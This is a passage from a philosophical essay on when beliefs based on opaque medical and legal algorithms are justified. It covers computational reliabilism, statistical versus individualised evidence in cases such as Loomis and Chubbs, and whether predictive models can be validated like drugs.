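Reliability indicators are methods, measurements, practices and expertise that help to make an algorithm reliable or show that it is. Durán compares them to the reasons for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics used to build it, the user's skill, and a scientific community able to accept or reject the user's findings. He divides the indicators into three types. The examples in the last column show how they might apply to a model of breast cancer recurrence.

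| Type of indicator | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, behaviour on unfamiliar cases | A held-out test on patients from other hospitals |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Use of expert knowledge and of established concepts and theories | Pathologists' knowledge that the appearance of tumour cells is related to spread |
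| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and testing by scientists and others | An independent group repeats the study and critics examine it |

Durán illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system researchers used in 2020 to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19. It connected diseases, genes and drugs using research papers and biomedical databases, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, especially in people with poor immunity. The researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the system, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug.

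The indicators vary in importance from case to case, and Durán gives no method for weighing them when they conflict. Two hospitals could therefore agree on every fact about a model but disagree about whether it is reliable enough to believe.

### The classifier of criminal faces

Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which measures how well it ranked cases. Durán mistakenly takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time.

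To check that the network hadn't memorised the photos, Wu and Zhang assigned the two labels at random and retrained it. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the original labels were related to something in the photos, but it doesn't show what. If the two sets of photos differed in some incidental way, such as how people had collected them, the network could have learned that difference and still passed this check. Wu and Zhang tried to account for lighting, angle and clothing, but nobody can list every possible difference.

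They nevertheless announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán argues that they were not justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their face, however accurately the network sorted the photos. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to research on why people commit crimes. He calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis". He thinks it can still lead to justified beliefs, but only after scientists connect its outputs to wider knowledge or test them, as they would test a suggested drug in clinical trials.

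A plain reliabilist might reject the classifier without appealing to Durán's second and third types of indicator. About 40% of the photos showed "criminals", but the share in the general population would be much lower. Suppose that 1% of people have convictions and that the network has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. A positive result would multiply the odds of a conviction by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99, so about 84% of the people flagged would have no conviction, and the belief that a flagged person is a criminal would usually be false.

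The harder case is a classifier that predicts convictions accurately in every population where anyone tests it. A plain reliabilist would have to accept that we are justified in believing that a flagged person has a conviction. This seems right if the belief is only about convictions. It would not support the claim that the person's face reveals a criminal nature, because the tests did not measure that. Durán is therefore objecting partly to a conclusion that goes beyond the test results, and a reliabilist can object to that too.

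Durán's second type of indicator is still useful, because background knowledge affects how strongly anyone should expect a model's record to continue. Pathologists have good reason to expect tumour tissue to contain information about whether a cancer will spread. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect the curve of a person's mouth to contain information about crime, so a good result is more likely to come from a flaw in the data. Two models with identical test results can therefore deserve different degrees of trust.

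### Which process, and over which cases

Goldman anticipated a difficulty that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later developed into the **generality problem**. In their example, Smith sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is one near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree in good light. Each has its own reliability, and Goldman's theory has no rule for choosing which one determines whether the belief is justified.

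The same question arises for the breast cancer program. Its user might be relying on AI predictions in general, on this program, on this program with one make of scanner, or on this program when the score is close to the cut-off. The program's labels might be highly reproducible overall but unstable for borderline scores, as with the sample that two laboratories labelled differently.

One reply appeals to common sense. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people naming objects almost always choose moderately general words, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Erik Olsson suggests that people also agree on how to describe the processes that produce beliefs, and some experiments support him. But a patient with an unusual tumour needs to know whether the model's overall reliability applies to her, and agreement about what to call the process doesn't establish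 that.

Lyons proposes that the relevant process is the complete algorithm and every condition that affects how it works, such as the lighting in Smith's case. This proposal is easier to apply to computers than to brains, because developers can state exactly which algorithm they used and test it under different conditions. They still have to discover which conditions matter. They also can't describe the case so narrowly that only one patient fits, for the same reason that a reference class with one member is useless.

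Goldman later replied that people can judge reliability without solving the problem. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he can conclude that her method is reliable without being able to describe it. This supports predictions about similar shots, but Henry knows less about how she would do from the other end of the court. Internalists face the reference class problem too, because a doctor who cites a validation study as evidence has to decide which patients it is evidence about.

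Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgement. The system wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with them, but the American results weren't enough to decide whether to trust it elsewhere.

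Updates can also change the process. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same facts about two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer version may be better on average and still be wrong about the second patient. The older version's record is only indirect evidence that the newer one is reliable.

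### Checking reliability from the outside

Computational reliabilism would lose much of its appeal if people had to look inside a model to tell whether it was reliable. They can run a held-out test without looking inside, but other indicators of reliability are harder to check. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, agree with Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, that people need some idea of where errors could come from. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give independent certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and how they have addressed them. A construction model is much less than a full account of how the system reaches each output, and developers can supply one for a black box.

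Humphreys, who introduced the definition of epistemic opacity, has argued that an algorithm with a high success rate can still make errors so serious that people should stop regarding it as reliable. For example, a program that has correctly identified many suspects might place one innocent person at a crime scene. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes this challenge seriously and discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software tried to store a horizontal velocity value that was too large for the space allotted to it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

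Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For Ariane 5, the missing indicator was formal verification, a mathematical check of the code. People can therefore suspend or revise their judgement of an algorithm when they find a gap in its indicators, without waiting for a disaster. This is sensible, but formal verification would have required engineers to read the code. Nobody can read a deep network's parameters in the same way to find the patient for whom it will fail. A missing indicator is also easier to identify after a failure than before one.

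The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on Durán and Jongsma's article. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say the commentators commonly question whether computational reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency, whether it is enough for trust, and what role it leaves for physicians. They attribute some of the resistance to a practice "too deeply rooted in transparency". One proposal from the exchange was that developers publish a model's goals, how they turned those goals into code, how well the model performs and how retraining affects its outputs. Doctors would then have access to many of the reliability indicators, which should satisfy some internalists.

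Other critics think the theory covers too little of what happens in hospitals. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call computational reliabilism essential for developing good systems, but say that it focuses on what engineers do in the laboratory. They describe a Google program for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit photographs. In clinics, where many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, it often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses. Unlike a validation study alone, Durán's later account can accommodate this failure, because it includes how people use and maintain a system.

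### From belief to treatment

Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a justified belief in an output isn't enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm flags a premature baby as being at increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, because the infection can kill. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups put safety first, and they can accept the same prediction but still disagree about treatment.

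A simple calculation shows why they can still disagree. Suppose the harm from delaying treatment for a real infection is *k* times the harm from unnecessary antibiotics. If the probability of infection is *p*, treating immediately does less expected harm when

*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

A doctor who thinks *k* is 20 will treat if the risk is above about 5%, while one who thinks *k* is 5 will treat only if it is above about 17%. If the algorithm gives a risk of 10%, only the first doctor will treat. Neither believes that the baby will develop sepsis, so the doctor who treats needs only a justified belief about the risk.

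Schmidt and Blatt think that the stakes can also affect whether a belief is justified. They use a well-known example about a man who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays. If little depends on it, he seems to know on Friday that the bank will be open the next day. If missing the bank would be disastrous, it seems that he ought to check first. They conclude that a diagnostic tool should have to be right more often than a tool for trivial tasks to count as reliable. Many philosophers instead say that high stakes change what people should do but not whether their beliefs are justified. Both views support demanding better evidence before a doctor acts on a dangerous recommendation.

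### When the doctor and the model disagree

If reliability is what justifies belief, a doctor who disagrees with a model should presumably defer to whichever of them is more reliable. Hatherley objects that the answer can depend on which patients someone uses for the comparison. Suppose a disease has a common form and a rare form, and the doctor and the model diagnose them with the following accuracy:

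| | Common form | Rare form | All patients, if 10% have the rare form | All patients, if 50% have the rare form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 94% | 60% | 91% | 77% |
| Doctor | 90% | 80% | 89% | 85% |

The model is more reliable than the doctor in a general hospital, where 10% of patients have the rare form, but less reliable in a specialist clinic, where half do. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison to the others, and concludes that doctors can't yet use computational reliabilism to resolve such disagreements.

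The problem is less serious if the doctor can tell which form a patient probably has. She should then follow the model for the common form and her own judgement for the rare one, whatever the overall figures. The problem remains serious if she can't tell, or if nobody has measured accuracy separately for patients like hers. Hatherley also says that claims of models outperforming experts have usually turned out to be exaggerated. That claim is less convincing after the emergency department study by Brodeur and colleagues, although the study compared the model with only two doctors, who worked from text alone.

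### Reliability of the doctor and model together

Schmidt and Blatt argue against asking only whether a model is reliable, because a person's belief also depends on how she interprets the output. They describe a rescue robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this to mean that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful. One person may therefore be forming beliefs reliably and the other not, even though they see the same output.

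Fewer than one in ten patients whom the breast cancer program labelled "High" had a recorded spread of the cancer within five years. A doctor who takes the label to mean that the cancer will probably spread in that time will therefore usually be wrong, while one who takes it to mean a risk of about 9% will have a well-supported belief. A validation study of the program can't show how many doctors misread the label this way.

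In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) revise computational reliabilism to take account of this. By their definition, a third party, such as a patient, is justified in believing a prediction that a doctor made with a model's help if and only if the doctor and the model reliably produce good predictions when they work together in that way. One indicator of this reliability is **complementarity**, which means that the two together make fewer errors than either alone. If the doctor in the table can recognise the two forms and relies on the model only for the common one, she will be right about 93% of the patients in the general hospital, compared with 91% for the model alone and 89% for her alone.

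Such gains are hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people with AI help often did better than people alone, but on prediction tasks they did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Similarly, Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians looking for brain dysfunction did better when they saw a statistical rule's answers, but still did worse than the rule alone.

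Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because nobody can improve on a perfect model. It isn't sufficient, since a poor doctor and a poor model may do slightly better together than apart and still be wrong most of the time. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some groups of patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want evidence about how doctors are trained, how they override the model, and how hospitals monitor results after updates.

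A patient usually can't assess any of this, and neither can most doctors. Schmidt and Blatt propose that certifiers test whether the intended users form true beliefs with the system, and that they certify the users' training as well as the technology. The patient's justification would then rest largely on her reasons to trust the certifiers. An internalist could accept those reasons because she has access to them, but they would help her only if the certifiers had tested doctors like hers and patients like her.

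## The demand for evidence about the individual

A patient could object that the breast cancer program's test results are about other people, even if certifiers had tested it on thousands of patients like her. Defendants make the same objection in court. Legal philosophers contrast bare statistical evidence with **individualised evidence**, which has a suitable connection to the facts of the particular case. They disagree about what that connection is and whether courts should insist on it.

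### The prison yard and the blue bus

Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, describes 100 prisoners exercising in a yard. Ninety-nine of them carry out a planned attack on a guard. Security footage shows the other one refusing to join in, but nobody can tell who he is. If prosecutors charge one of the 100, say Jones, the probability that he is guilty is 99%. Lawyers who put a figure on "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction, usually choose about 90 to 95%. Yet it seems unjust to convict Jones on this evidence. The same evidence would be enough to convict all 100 prisoners, although the prosecutors know that one is innocent.

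In the blue bus case, a bus causes a crash and nobody can say which company it belonged to. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* describes a version in which the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. To win a civil case, the victim normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not, and 80% is over half. But it seems wrong to hold the company liable just because it runs most of the buses, and a Massachusetts court rejected a similar claim in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945).

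People react differently if there is a witness. In Gardiner's example, half the taxis in town are red and half are green, and a woman hit by a taxi says it was red. In tests under similar conditions, she identifies the colour correctly 70% of the time, so the probability that the taxi was red is 70%. In another version, she couldn't see the colour, but the Red Taxi company runs 75% of the taxis. The probability is higher in the second version, yet courts are much more likely to decide for her in the first. This puzzle is known as the proof paradox.

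The market shares still matter when there is a witness. If only a quarter of the taxis were red, her testimony would multiply the odds that a red one hit her by 70/30, from 1:3 to 7:9, and the taxi would still more probably be green. A court that ignored the shares would wrongly conclude that it was probably red.

### Causal connection

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the taxi company's market share lacks a causal connection to the accident. On her account, evidence is individualised if it has an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact that the defendant caused the harm. For example, if a red taxi hit the victim, that would explain why she says it was red. The evidence can also be a cause of the crime, as when a gambling debt leads to a theft. Or the evidence and the crime can have a common cause, as when a man in a rage insults a police officer and later attacks a pedestrian.

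By this test, a program that looks for tumours on chest scans resembles a witness, because a tumour changes the image and the image changes the output. The breast cancer program predicts a spread that hasn't happened yet, so the spread can't have caused the High label, but features of the tumour might cause both. A loan score built only from age and address is more like a market share, but losing a job might cause someone both to move to a cheaper district and to miss payments. The test therefore doesn't clearly separate the breast cancer program from the loan score.

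Misleading evidence is the main difficulty for Thomson. If Jones is innocent, his guilt can't have caused a witness to accuse him, so on her account the accusation isn't individualised evidence. A jury would have to know whether he was guilty before it could tell what kind of evidence it had. Evidence can also be causally connected to an offence and still seem inadequate. Gardiner discusses a venue that sells 10 tickets for an event that 80 people attend. One of them, Oppy, sneaked in because he saw so many others doing it. The number of gatecrashers helped to cause his offence, but the fact that 70 of the 80 people didn't pay still seems too little to convict him.

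### Sensitivity

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test: whether the evidence would probably have been different if the claim had been false. They called evidence that passes this test sensitive. If the taxi had been green, the witness would probably not have said it was red, but the Red Taxi company would have had the same share of the market. Sensitivity in this sense is closer to a medical test's specificity than to its sensitivity, since it concerns what happens when the condition is absent.

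The test also fits a puzzle about lotteries. Someone who holds one of a million tickets doesn't seem to know that he has lost until he reads the winning number in the newspaper, even if a misprint is as unlikely as a win. If he had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed his number, but his odds would still have been one in a million.

Researchers can test a model for this kind of sensitivity without looking inside it, by changing the input. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* describes such a test of the classifier that detected Covid partly from how patients were positioned. Its developers had taken X-rays of patients with and without Covid from different sources, and the two sets differed in irrelevant ways, such as how much space there was above the shoulders. When researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' X-rays, the classifier did worse. It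 had responded to each patient's own image, but partly to irrelevant features of that image.

A loan score built from age and address clearly fails the test, because a borrower who defaults would have had the same age and address if he had repaid. The breast cancer program is a harder case. A patient's cancer might spread when it would not have done so if one stray cell had died. Her slide, and therefore her label, would have been the same either way. The label may be sensitive to features of the tumour that make a spread likely, but not to the spread itself. Many predictions fail the test for this reason, including those doctors make without a program.

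Sensitivity, like causation, has trouble with misleading evidence, because a false belief can't be sensitive. Enoch and his colleagues reply that sensitivity marks only good individualised evidence. But Gardiner thinks some sensitive evidence is inadequate. In her example, a woman asks two lovers to take a DNA test to find out which is her child's father. The laboratory contaminates the samples and can say only that Tom is 90% likely to be the father. If Tom is the father, the result is sensitive to that fact, but Gardiner doubts that a court should rely on it.

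Enoch and his colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity, or the knowledge it makes possible, for its own sake. They call doing so "knowledge fetishism", an idea they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. They reject bare statistics for a practical reason. If the court will convict Jones because he was in the yard, he has less reason to stay out of the attack. Gardiner replies that most crimes wouldn't happen if the offender held back, so there would be no investigation and he would still have a reason to obey the law. The incentive argument fits the prison yard much better than an ordinary assault, and it doesn't apply to tumours, which don't respond to incentives.

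### Normic support

The philosopher Martin Smith says that evidence **normically supports** a claim if, given that evidence, it would be less normal for the claim to be false than true, in the sense of needing more explanation. If a camera clearly shows Jones hitting the guard but he didn't do it, something must explain the mismatch, perhaps that someone altered the recording. If the evidence is only that 99 of 100 prisoners took part, and Jones turns out to be the one who refused, no such explanation is needed, because one of the prisoners had to be the exception.

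Unlike the results of the other two tests, the result of this one doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty, so a jury can use it. But the test relies on a notion of normality, which Smith distinguishes from frequency, and the details are hard to get right. Gardiner points out that, on one of Smith's definitions, the length of a polar bear's paws normically supports the claim that grass is green, because grass is green in all the most normal situations, however long the bear's paws are. She still thinks some version of the idea might work.

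When a scan classifier reports a tumour that isn't there, a radiologist will look for an explanation, such as an old scar. If a lending program predicts that a borrower from a poor district will default and he repays his loan, nobody needs an explanation. The classifier therefore passes Smith's test and the lending program fails it, but the classifier's result is less clear if it is a black box. Suppose it is wrong about one positive result in twenty, and nobody can find anything unusual about those patients. Each error presumably has an explanation somewhere in the network's arithmetic, but to the doctor it will look much like bad luck in a lottery.

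### Loomis and Chubbs

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, applied Smith's test to programs from two American criminal cases and reached opposite conclusions about them.

In *State v. Loomis*, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because a commercial program called COMPAS had rated him at high risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses 137 items of information from a person's criminal record and an interview. Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to an individualised sentence. In 2016 the appeal court conceded that COMPAS compares a person with a similar group and doesn't predict "the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend". But it upheld the sentence because the judge had also had information about Loomis himself.

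Schmidt and colleagues conclude that COMPAS supplies only bare statistical evidence. If a man with a high score never reoffends, this needs no special explanation, because some people with high scores don't. They contrast the score with a mother's testimony that her son has been taking harder drugs and getting into more and more trouble for years. If he suddenly stopped, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a stabilising relationship.

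This contrast is less clear than it seems, because the mother's account also relies on a generalisation about other people. It supports a prediction only because people in her son's situation usually carry on as before. Her prediction might also be less accurate than the program's, although COMPAS is right only about 65% of the time. The judge who sentences a man is asking how likely he is to reoffend, not whether he did something in the past, and the rate of reoffending among similar people seems a reasonable kind of answer to that question.

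Schmidt and colleagues take a better argument from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen. A longer sentence makes a man bear a burden for the benefit of others. If he receives it because of what other people with his background have done, and he can't change that background, he can complain of unfairness even if the score is accurate.

In *People v. Chubbs*, police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a murder in 1977. His DNA profile was in a national database and matched DNA from the scene, and nothing else connected him to the crime. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times as likely if Chubbs had left the DNA as if an unrelated Black person had. Schmidt and colleagues take the suspects to be the roughly 800,000 Black men who lived in California at the time, so the odds that Chubbs was the source start at about 1 to 800,000. The match raises them to

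1.62 × 10¹⁸ / 800,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹²,

or about two trillion to one.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a court can reason from a DNA match to its best explanation, against the objection that a false match would just be very bad luck, with nothing to explain, as in the prison yard. If Chubbs left the DNA, one chain of events accounts for everything. If he didn't, a second man left it, and that man's profile matches Chubbs's by an enormous coincidence. The first explanation is simpler and more coherent, so in their view the match normally supports his guilt.

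They don't think a high probability is always enough. If the final probability were only 95%, a chance match would be unremarkable and the evidence would not be individualised. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can't reason this way either, because the claim that his ticket lost does not explain the odds. However, they give no figure for how large the coincidence must be, so it is hard to tell how much individualised evidence depends on the explanation and how much it depends on the probability.

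The verdict also depends on TrueAllele's figure, which Schmidt and colleagues assume is correct. The laboratory that first analysed the DNA estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match. By that estimate, about 80 other men in the pool would match too, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be about 1%. The defence could not properly test TrueAllele's figure, because the program's code was a trade secret. A court may never have decided whether the figure was enough. Schmidt and colleagues say that Chubbs was convicted on this evidence, but according to the headline of the news story they cite, he pleaded no contest.

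A doctor can reason to the best explanation of a scan classifier's output too. If it reports a tumour, the most likely explanation may be that there is one. But she has to compare this with the other possible explanations, and with a black-box model she may not know what they are. A doctor using the Covid classifier, for example, would probably not have thought that its output could depend on the space above her patient's shoulders.

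### Whether opacity deprives doctors of knowledge

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor much like the one in the breast cancer example. He uses a reliable but opaque system to predict a patient's risk of recurrence. They argue that he doesn't know that its prediction is correct, even when it is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system is opaque.
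2. AI systems can malfunction.
3. The doctor can't check whether the output is correct.
4. The stakes are high.
5. Therefore, relative to the doctor's perspective, his belief could easily be false, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.
6. Someone knows something only if, relative to his perspective, his belief could not easily be false.
7. Therefore, the doctor doesn't know. If his belief is true, he is lucky.

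The sixth step is a version of what philosophers call the safety condition. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because he would have formed the same belief a minute later and been wrong.

The first premise is true of many systems. Opacity matters to the argument because it can hide a malfunction, but it doesn't make a belief unsafe by itself. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* gives the example of a program that has to determine whether *x* is 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is also 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the question, and outputs "1" if the result is above 0.5. The result is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, so the program is always right even though it uses *y*. A far more complicated program could do the same without anyone understanding how.

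Every instrument can malfunction, so the second premise needs to be about how easily this happens, which can vary from place to place. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* describes a hypothetical Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it correctly flags 100 Covid patients at each of two hospitals. If the first hospital has one SARS patient, 99% of the positive results there are right. If the second has 50, only two-thirds are right, and a doctor there could easily be wrong about any patient the detector flags. A doctor who knows which diseases the detector mistakes for Covid, and how common they are in her hospital, can judge how easily it could be wrong without knowing how it works.

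The third premise is the most important, and how far it holds depends on the task. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that deep networks used on medical images tend to be overconfident and that users can't detect this from the output alone. Comparing many outputs with what happened to the patients does reveal the overconfidence. A doctor can confirm a reported tumour with a biopsy, but nobody can confirm a prediction of recurrence by the time the patient has to decide about treatment. The doctor can still have the slide scanned again to see whether the label changes.

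A model's reasons would give doctors another way to check its output. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that opacity makes it harder for clinicians to test an output against their own knowledge, so a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes be better for patients. *Critical Engagement* claims that doctors can improve their own judgements if they can assess a model's reasons as they would a colleague's. Both claims concern what doctors do when they receive reasons, so researchers can test them by comparing patients' outcomes. The claims may well hold for some tasks and not for others.

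As for the fourth premise, philosophers disagree about whether high stakes make knowledge harder to obtain. If they do, high stakes must also raise the standard for the doctor's own estimate of the risk. Ignoring the system doesn't avoid the problem, because the patient still has to decide about treatment, and the doctor's unaided judgement may be wrong more often than the system.

The argument may also count against ordinary laboratory tests. A doctor who receives a potassium result from a hospital laboratory usually can't see how the analyser produced it. Analysers sometimes malfunction, she may have no time to repeat the test, and a wrong result could kill the patient. Yet most people would say that she knows the patient's potassium level. One could reply that technicians understand the analyser and regularly test it on samples with known values. But technicians can regularly test a black-box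 model too, so this reply partly supports better monitoring rather than transparency.

Even if the argument succeeds, the doctor still has useful knowledge. He may not know that this patient's risk is 9%, but he can know that the program labelled her High and that about 9% of patients with that label had a recorded spread within five years. Whether he may act on this is a separate question. Holm (2023) contrasts two views about what justifies using an opaque output in medicine. On the Validation View, established tests of safety and reliability are enough. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, clinicians also need an explanation of why the system produced the output.

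### The case for accepting statistics

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, calls the idea behind the proof paradox the Powerful Intuition. It holds that there is an important difference between proving something about a person and proving it about many others who resemble him. He sets against it the Anodyne Thought, that there is always a reason to want accurate verdicts, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh it. If an algorithm makes verdicts more accurate, this counts in its favour, and Chiao finds no argument that cancels this reason.

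He points out that individualised evidence also rests on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people are usually good enough at recognising what they saw. A judge who refuses bail because a man has a drug problem and no steady job is relying on what people with those problems tend to do. An algorithm that uses a few such facts also relies on generalisations, but researchers have tested them, while the judge's come from her own experience.

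Courts also use statistics more often than the prison yard example suggests, as the philosopher Lewis Ross has stressed. They accept DNA matches from databases and sometimes accept statistics when a company has harmed so many people that proving each case separately would cost too much. Refusing statistics can look unjust. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented figures showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court ruled against him five to four, holding that even if the figures were sound, they did not show that anyone had discriminated against him in particular.

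Chiao also doubts that the evidence in the prison yard is as poor as it looks. Suppose that 9,900 innocent people elsewhere in town were suspects too. A rule that everyone in the yard is guilty would then identify all 99 attackers and clear 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people, which would be extraordinary for a medical test. If only the prisoners were suspects, the same rule would clear nobody. This seems to explain much of what is troubling about the original case, where the 99% is only a base rate and nobody has done anything to distinguish Jones from the other prisoners. A good scan classifier does distinguish between patients, because its output changes the odds for the person scanned.

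Gardiner argues that a court wrongs an innocent person if it convicts him and can say only "you win some you lose some". Chiao answers that a man who spends years in prison for a crime he didn't commit is wronged no less if a mistaken witness put him there. Chiao seems right about the harm. Gardiner's argument is stronger as a claim about what the court owed the man before convicting him, including a real attempt to find out whether he did it.

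Refusing to use an accurate method also harms people. In medicine, these are the patients whose disease a doctor misses. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a physician might in principle be liable for not using a high-performing AI device if it would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. But the article treats opacity and poor performance in real hospitals as reasons to limit any duty to use such devices.

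### Blame and diagnosis

The proof paradox is mostly about blame, where the reasons for demanding individualised evidence are strongest. A conviction condemns someone for what he did, burdens him partly for other people's benefit, and is supposed to give people a reason to behave well. A diagnosis does none of these things. The patient usually suffers most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis, whether it is a false alarm or a missed disease, so she has good reason to want whichever method makes fewer serious errors.

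A medical version of the prison yard case shows the difference. Suppose 100 wedding guests give blood samples, and a laboratory finds a dangerous infection in 99 of them but loses the labels. If a safe antibiotic cures the infection and there is no time to repeat the tests, a doctor should treat all 100 guests. The healthy guest would take a few unnecessary pills, but it would be odd for him to say the doctor had wronged him. If the only treatment were a risky operation, the doctor should take new samples first because of the harm the operation might do to the healthy guest, not because a statistic is the wrong kind of evidence.

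Blame can't be the whole explanation. Nobody blames the man with the lottery ticket, yet he still doesn't seem to know that he has lost. Likewise, a doctor who has only a group's frequency should tell her patient how likely the disease is, not that he has it. She should also order a further test if it is cheap and could change the treatment, just as the ticket holder should check the newspaper before throwing his ticket away.

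Some medical predictions lead to decisions that harm one person for the sake of others. A hospital may give its last intensive care bed to someone else because a model predicts that a patient will die anyway, or a psychiatrist may detain a man because people with his history are often violent. The detained man can make the same complaint as Loomis, and greater accuracy would not fully answer it.

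## Whether predictive models can be tested like drugs

A patient who wants the method that makes fewer serious errors needs a way to identify it. For drugs, doctors rely on randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a new drug or the usual treatment and then compare their outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing how the drug works. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge black-box models in much the same way.

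### London's argument

In outline, he argues as follows:

1. Structural engineers can explain their decisions because they know nearly all the causes that affect whether a structure stands.
2. Doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works.
3. Where people know the causes only in part, careful testing is better evidence that something works than an explanation of how it works.
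4. Researchers can test a black-box model carefully without understanding it.
5. Less accurate models harm patients, because doctors who use them miss more disease or order more unnecessary tests.
6. Therefore, doctors should not prefer a less accurate model just because they can explain it. They would need good evidence that the explanation brings benefits large enough to make up for the extra errors.

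The first step is roughly right, although building codes also use formulas that engineers fitted to test results. On the second step, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. London borrows an example from Aristotle, in which one man knows from experience that chicken is good for people's health, and another knows only the theory that lean meat is. The first may well give better advice. Medical theories have also seriously misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this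 theory was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group.

These cases show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that an untested treatment works, but an explanation can still help doctors judge where a tested treatment will fail. Doctors now know that aspirin makes blood clot less easily, so they can expect it to cause trouble in operations where bleeding is dangerous, including those that no aspirin trial covered. London can accept this, because his conclusion leaves room for explanations that bring proven benefits. But the aspirin example suggests that explanation matters most when doctors go beyond the conditions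 of the trial, which they routinely do.

London also thinks a model needs more than a good score on a held-out test. He wants hospitals to use a model only for the tasks on which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the model on data from varied settings and look for the conditions under which it becomes inaccurate. Researchers should then run a prospective trial, following patients from the time doctors start using the model, to compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients. After that, hospitals should keep auditing the model as medical care changes.

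The validation study of ArteraAI Breast compared the program's labels with patients' later outcomes, but it did not compare patients whose doctors used the program with patients whose doctors didn't. By London's standard, the study supports the claim that the High label identifies women at higher risk, but not yet the claim that women do better when their doctors use the program.

### Whether lithium is a good comparison

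Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who thinks the comparison with lithium is a poor one. A doctor may not know how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but she knows she chose it because he has severe mood swings and resembles the people in the trials. If the trials included few people of his age or ethnicity, she can decide against it. When a black-box model recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

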